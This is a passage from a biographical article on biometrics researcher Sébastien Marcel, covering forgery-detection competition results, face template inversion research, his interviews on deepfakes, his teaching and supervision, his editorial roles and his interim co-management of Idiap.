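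They ranked detectors by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines precision (P), the share of a detector's positive answers that are correct, with recall (R), the share of actual positives it finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The real documents counted for 70% of the final score and the FantasyID cards for 30%. Only six teams beat TruFor, which the organisers had supplied as a baseline. The table shows the top four.

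| Entry | FantasyID | Real documents | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight (Sun Yat-sen University) | 0.991 | 0.719 | 0.801 |
| Incode | 0.868 | 0.753 | 0.788 |
| EdgeDoc (Idiap) | 0.958 | 0.711 | 0.785 |
| UAM-Biometrics | 0.712 | 0.788 | 0.765 |
| TruFor (baseline) | 0.807 | 0.662 | 0.706 |

Sunlight made almost no mistakes on FantasyID but came third among these entries on real documents. No detector did better than chance on the hardest forgeries, which changed a single piece of text, such as a name or a date of birth, and blended the edges into the background. In a second contest, where the task was to mark which pixels had changed, the entries also did poorly on small areas of text.

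The Sunlight team noticed that the genuine training images had less JPEG compression than the forged ones. A detector could therefore score well on FantasyID partly by recognising compression, although Sunlight varied the compression during training. *EdgeDoc* (George and Marcel, 2025) describes the third-placed entry, which came from Marcel's own group. Marcel was therefore an organiser and a co-author of a competing system, though the hidden test set and identical test conditions limited any advantage.

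Outside researchers have found similar weaknesses. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026) tested publicly available models on unseen synthetic identity cards. Even the strongest model missed more than 25% of the attacks.

The work has also led to a product. The Swiss innovation agency Innosuisse funded an 18-month deepfake detection project between Idiap and PXL Vision, according to Biometric Update's *PXL Vision to collaborate with Idiap for research project to fight deepfakes*. PXL Vision now offers its customers a deepfake detector and quotes Marcel in the announcement, but the announcement is not evidence of how well the detector works on new fakes.

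### Reconstructing faces from templates

Marcel and Hatef Otroshi Shahreza, his doctoral student at EPFL from 2020 to 2024, showed that a stolen face template, which is a list of numbers, can be turned back into an image of the face. This is called template inversion and uses a neural network. The image may resemble the person closely enough for a face recognition system to accept it, even when only part of the template has leaked. Deleting the original photographs is therefore not enough to protect people. The findings support encrypting templates, or transforming them with a secret key so that the operator can cancel a stolen template and issue a new one. A 2022 paper by the two and several colleagues combined both methods. Marcel and Otroshi Shahreza also reconstructed faces from some protected templates, so developers need to test a protection against inversion before relying on it.

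### Public statements

Marcel has described biometrics as generally reliable but never perfect. In *There is no such thing as infallible technology*, an interview with Beauté from 2023 or later, he said that phones let an intruder in about once per 1,000 attempts. He said manufacturers accept this so that the phone almost always opens for its owner. In the same interview, he warned that attackers could inject a deepfake between the camera and the software.

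An error rate such as one in 1,000 normally does not include attacks. In Marcel's own 2018 results, Facenet made no errors with ordinary impostors but accepted 95% of the higher-quality deepfakes. The researchers fed those videos directly to a system that had no attack detection, so the 95% is not an estimate of how easily someone could unlock a phone.

Marcel said that biometric data was unlikely to be stolen from a phone because it stays in a protected chip, but that central databases were at risk and should keep no raw data. The work on template inversion supports his concern about databases, but it also shows that leaving out raw data is not enough if the templates are unprotected. He also called it "contradictory and illogical" to fear biometrics while posting photographs online, which he considered much riskier. Public photographs do give attackers material for deepfakes, but none of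 his studies compares the two risks, and people can choose what they post more easily than they can refuse a biometric check at a border.

He has been cautious about the prospects for detecting deepfakes. "This problem is not going to be solved today," he said in Swissinfo's *How Swiss scientists are trying to spot deepfakes*, from about March 2020. He said the aim was to improve detectors until making malicious deepfakes was no longer worth the cost. The problem was still unsolved in the 2025 competition, where some forgeries defeated every detector. Those forgeries were made by adapting an existing AI tool, so there is little sign that his goal is near.

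In Swissinfo's *How deepfakes are impacting our vision of reality*, apparently from 2021, Marcel predicted fakes that could reproduce anyone's face and voice in real time. The 2023 study confirmed that convincing fakes of both were possible, though it did not test live impersonation. According to the article, Marcel also said that the technology of the time could manipulate only images, not sound. At least as the journalist worded it, this claim was too strong, since Swissinfo's earlier article had reported that most of the few known deepfake frauds used imitated voices.

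Marcel returned to the subject in IDnow's *IA générative et deepfakes*, an undated interview from about 2023 or 2024. He said that no method could yet detect audio-visual deepfakes directly, so researchers had to analyse sound and picture separately and combine the results. But in 2018 he and Korshunov had tried a detector that analysed both together, so it would be more accurate to say that such methods did not work well enough. He also proposed labels showing whether an image had been edited or generated, and said that "there will always be deepfakes". In the interview as published, he recommends using a provider like IDnow, which sells identity verification, so that advice deserves less weight than his technical comments.

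At the ID4Africa conference on 12 May 2026, Marcel said that the way to trust a vendor is "testing, testing and testing", with international standards and independent laboratories (slides for Marcel (2026), *Emerging threats in Digital Identity*). Idiap runs such a laboratory, so he has an interest in recommending this, but his research supports it. His research also shows that the choice of test matters, since Sunlight's detector looked almost perfect on FantasyID and much weaker on real documents. He named the standard ISO/IEC 30107, which covers presentation attacks, so a certificate based on it does not show that a product can stop an injected deepfake.

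Marcel has spoken about generative AI in phishing, scams and misinformation, but he does not appear to have commented publicly on broader AI risks, such as losing control of advanced systems.

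## Teaching, editorial work and the management of Idiap

Marcel has taught alongside his research since 2013, mainly at three Swiss institutions. In January and February 2010, he was a visiting associate professor at the University of Cagliari, which later joined TABULA RASA.

### The School of Criminal Justice in Lausanne

Since 2018 Marcel has taught a master's course in biometrics at the School of Criminal Justice, the part of the University of Lausanne (UNIL) that trains forensic scientists. He created the course and teaches it alone every autumn. It counts for three of the 120 credits that UNIL requires for the degree. In 2020 it had ten lectures, four practical sessions and a final exam, according to Idiap's *Master Course Biometrics 2020* (2020). Students specialising in physical identification had to take it, and those in chemical criminalistics or digital investigation could choose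 it. Between 12 and 42 students took it each year from 2018 to 2024, 164 in all.

The identification students also study fingerprints, DNA, tool marks, firearms and handwriting. They work on fictitious cases and learn to present their findings as an expert would to a court, as UNIL describes the programme. An expert's task differs from that of a phone, which only has to accept or reject a face. The expert has to explain how strongly a resemblance supports the claim that two pictures show the same person, and the court then weighs this with the other evidence. The programme therefore emphasises probabilistic methods. The standard one in forensic science is the likelihood ratio,

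LR = p(E | same person) / p(E | different people),

where E is the evidence, for example the similarity score between two faces.

Suppose comparing a face from a security camera with a suspect's photograph gives a score that occurs in 20% of comparisons of the same person and in 0.1% of comparisons of different people. The ratio of these percentages is 200, so the score multiplies the odds that the suspect is the person on camera by 200. The final odds also depend on the other evidence. If that evidence put the odds at 1 to 1,000, they are now 200 to 1,000, or 1 to 5. Marcel's early face authentication systems used the logarithm of a similar ratio as their score.

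In 2021 he added a practical session in which students tried to fool face and fingerprint recognition systems. The exercise teaches future investigators that a successful biometric login does not prove that the person was there. He added sessions on analysing faces and voices in 2022 and an online session on face spoofing in 2023.

Marcel was a lecturer at the University of Lausanne until 2021, when he became a titular professor (*professeur titulaire*). Canton de Vaud's *Loi sur l'Université de Lausanne* (2004) defines the professorial body as ordinary, associate and assistant professors, and lists titular professors separately, with lecturers and visiting professors. In a 2015 document on its teaching staff, the university described "titular professor" as a title and the three professorial ranks as functions. Marcel's CV describes his appointment as external, and his main post is still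 at Idiap.

He also works with the school on a CHF 87,000 project to identify people in historical portraits, funded from 2025 to 2026 by the Loterie Romande, the lottery of French-speaking Switzerland. The other partners are the University of Oxford and the Musée d'art et d'histoire in Geneva, which has many portraits of unidentified people. Marcel's group took face recognition models trained on photographs and adapted them to paintings. One question is whether a series of portraits attributed to Jean-Étienne Liotard shows Marie Antoinette and her sister Maria Carolina. Idiap's *Annual Report 2025* explains the method but reports no identification. A high similarity score would be weaker evidence here than with photographs, since a painter can change a face to flatter the sitter or follow a fashion.

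### EPFL and UniDistance

Marcel taught a doctoral course at EPFL, Fundamentals in Statistical Pattern Recognition, every two years from 2013. It prepared students for more advanced courses in machine learning. They studied how standard algorithms work and then programmed them in Python using Bob, the group's toolbox. The first version included regression, linear discriminant analysis, Gaussian mixture models and simple neural networks. Marcel added support vector machines and hidden Markov models in 2015, and decision trees and convolutional neural networks in 2021. He had used many of these methods himself, including hidden Markov models for gestures and support vector machines for detecting spoofing.

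He gradually handed over more of the teaching to André Anjos, his co-author on Bob and BEAT:

| Year | Students | Marcel's share | Anjos's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 11 | 100% | Practical sessions only |
| 2015 | 20 | 90% | 10% |
| 2017 | 29 | 80% | 20% |
| 2019 | 25 | 70% | 30% |
| 2021 | 24 | 60% | 40% |
| 2023 | 20 | 40% | 50% |

A third lecturer, Olivier Canévet, taught the remaining 10% in 2023.

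Marcel's CV is inconsistent about when he stopped teaching the course, giving 2023 in the employment history and 2025 in the teaching summary. Its table of EPFL courses ends in 2023, but it may be out of date, since the table for Lausanne ends in 2024 and he still teaches there. Marcel reports an overall student rating of 5.4 without giving the scale. He also quotes more than ten student comments, all favourable, but he chose them himself.

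Marcel was the scientific head of a certificate in biometrics and privacy at UniDistance, a Swiss distance-learning university, from January 2017 to late 2019. The programme was for citizens, decision makers and public authorities who wanted to understand the technology and the rules on data protection. He taught its introductory module on biometrics.

He also coordinated the curriculum of a master's degree in artificial intelligence that Idiap and UniDistance ran jointly. It had 14 modules and ten professors, and students combined lectures with work in a company. Marcel taught the biometrics module alone and shared two machine learning modules equally with Anjos and two other Idiap researchers. Classes had 8 to 12 students. He lists no teaching there after 2022, but the degree continues, and the two institutions strengthened their partnership in September 2026.

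### Doctoral students

Marcel lists 17 doctoral students he has supervised or co-supervised, 16 at EPFL and one at Lausanne. The list includes Parsa Rahimi, who started in 2022 and had not finished by April 2026.

Several of Marcel's former students have continued to work with him. Tiago de Freitas Pereira first came to Idiap in 2012 as a visiting master's student and finished his doctorate in 2019. He researched heterogeneous face recognition, which compares faces across different kinds of image, such as a photograph and a drawing. He taught the practical sessions of the EPFL course from 2015 to 2021. In 2021 he and Marcel published a measure of how fairly a verification system treats different groups of people, and in 2024 he co-authored a paper on adjusting similarity scores to make face recognition fairer.

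Guillaume Heusch, who finished in 2009, led a 2020 study that used short-wave infrared images to detect spoofing. Amir Mohammadi finished in 2020 and later helped create the FantasyID dataset of invented identity cards. These examples come from Marcel's own publication list, which favours people who stayed in touch with him and contains little about the careers of the others.

Four of his awards from the European Association for Biometrics were for papers whose first authors were his doctoral students: Anindya Roy (2012), Laurent El Shafey (2014), Pereira (2019) and Hatef Otroshi Shahreza (2023). Otroshi Shahreza's paper measured how easily someone could tell that two protected templates came from the same person.

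Marcel has also sat on the juries of 16 other doctoral candidates, in Switzerland, France, Finland, Malta, Brazil, Australia and the United States. A jury reads the thesis, questions the candidate and decides whether the work deserves a doctorate.

### Journals, conferences and the Handbook

Marcel has been an associate editor of three journals published by IEEE, the international association of electrical and computer engineers:

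| Journal | Years |
|---|---|
| *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* | 2013–2016 |
| *IEEE Signal Processing Letters* | 2017–2018 |
| *IEEE Transactions on Biometrics, Behavior, and Identity Science* | 2019–2022 |

An associate editor chooses the experts who will review a submitted paper, then decides, or recommends to the editor-in-chief, whether to accept it, reject it or ask for changes. This gives the editor influence over which methods researchers take seriously, though only one paper at a time and subject to the reviewers' reports. It can also create conflicts of interest, because editors in a small field often publish in the journals they edit. Marcel co-authored at least eight papers in the third journal during his years there. Journals normally deal with such conflicts by giving an editor's own papers to a colleague.

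Marcel was a guest editor of a 2014 special issue on biometric spoofing in the first of these journals, and of a 2015 special issue on biometric security and privacy in *IEEE Signal Processing Magazine*. A guest editor chooses the theme of a special issue and handles its papers.

From 2017 to 2019 he was vice-president for conferences of the IEEE Biometrics Council, which brings together the IEEE societies interested in biometrics. The vice-president oversees the conferences that the council sponsors. In 2024 he was general chair of the International Joint Conference on Biometrics, one of the field's main meetings. A general chair is responsible for the whole event, including its organising committee, budget and venue, while programme chairs usually run the selection of papers. He has also chaired competitions at two other conferences. Competition organisers choose the data, the attacks and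 the measure of error, and so influence what other laboratories try to improve.

His longest editorial commitment is Springer's *Handbook of Biometric Anti-Spoofing*. He was lead editor of all three editions. The first came out in 2014, the year TABULA RASA ended, and the second in 2019. Marcel dates the third, edited with Fierrez and Evans, to 2022, but a bookseller's page gives 25 February 2023. The dates may differ because an online edition came out before the printed one.

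The editors of such a book decide which topics deserve a chapter and whom to invite to write it. The third edition has 595 pages and covers attacks on face, fingerprint, iris, voice, vein and signature recognition. It also covers competitions, datasets, international standards and the law on manipulated images, and some authors provide the code behind their results. Marcel writes that the handbook started "a new book topic" and that readers had downloaded its chapters 59,000 times before the third edition appeared. Three editions in about nine years suggest steady demand. In 2019 Marcel also co-edited a handbook on vein recognition.

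### Fellowships

The International Association for Pattern Recognition (IAPR) elected Marcel a fellow in 2024, and IEEE did so in 2025. IEEE limits the number of new fellows each year to 0.1% of its voting members.

According to his page at Idiap, Marcel was made an IEEE Fellow for "contributions to biometrics security and privacy". This wording may be a summary rather than the official citation, the short statement that IEEE issues for every new fellow. The page gives no reason for his IAPR fellowship.

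### Interim management of Idiap

Marcel held several internal posts at Idiap before he joined its management. He has belonged to its research committee since 2008, and from 2018 to 2024 he was in the group that handles daily administration. He chaired the ethics committee from 2018 to 2020 and the committee for recruiting new researchers in 2019 and 2020. Since 2020 he has been one of four senior scientists whom the Foundation Council, Idiap's governing body, appointed to help steer the institute's research.

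In 2022 the council chose Andrea Cavallaro, then a professor at Queen Mary University of London, to succeed the retiring director, Hervé Bourlard, according to EPFL's *Andrea Cavallaro to be Idiap's new director* (2022). In June 2025 the council replaced Cavallaro with an interim team of four. Marcel serves on the team as a senior research scientist and still leads his research group. The other members are Christophe Rossa, the finance director, Aïda El Faiz, a legal adviser, and Joël Dumoulin, the head of technology transfer.

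The team runs Idiap on an annual budget of CHF 17 million. The institute had the equivalent of 157 full-time staff at the end of 2025 and 84 active projects that year. In the annual report, the four wrote that their priorities were to keep Idiap's activities going, support its staff and preserve the quality of its research. Anne-Laure Couchepin, president of the council that appointed them, praised them in the same report for maintaining continuity and cohesion.

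On 11 March 2026, Idiap announced that it was looking for a new director, who would also have an academic post at EPFL's School of Engineering. Jean-Philippe Thiran chairs the search committee, which consists of members of the Foundation Council and representatives of EPFL and Idiap. An early version of Idiap's job advertisement (2026) set a deadline of 31 May. The version updated on 11 June gave no deadline and still invited applications, although the committee had planned to start evaluating candidates on 1 June. The new director will chair an executive board that runs the institute collectively.

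In September 2026, Idiap's *Management* page still listed Marcel and the other three as the interim team. None of the headlines on Idiap's *News* page up to 29 October reported the appointment of a director. On 5 October, Idiap announced that it was also recruiting a deputy director of operations.
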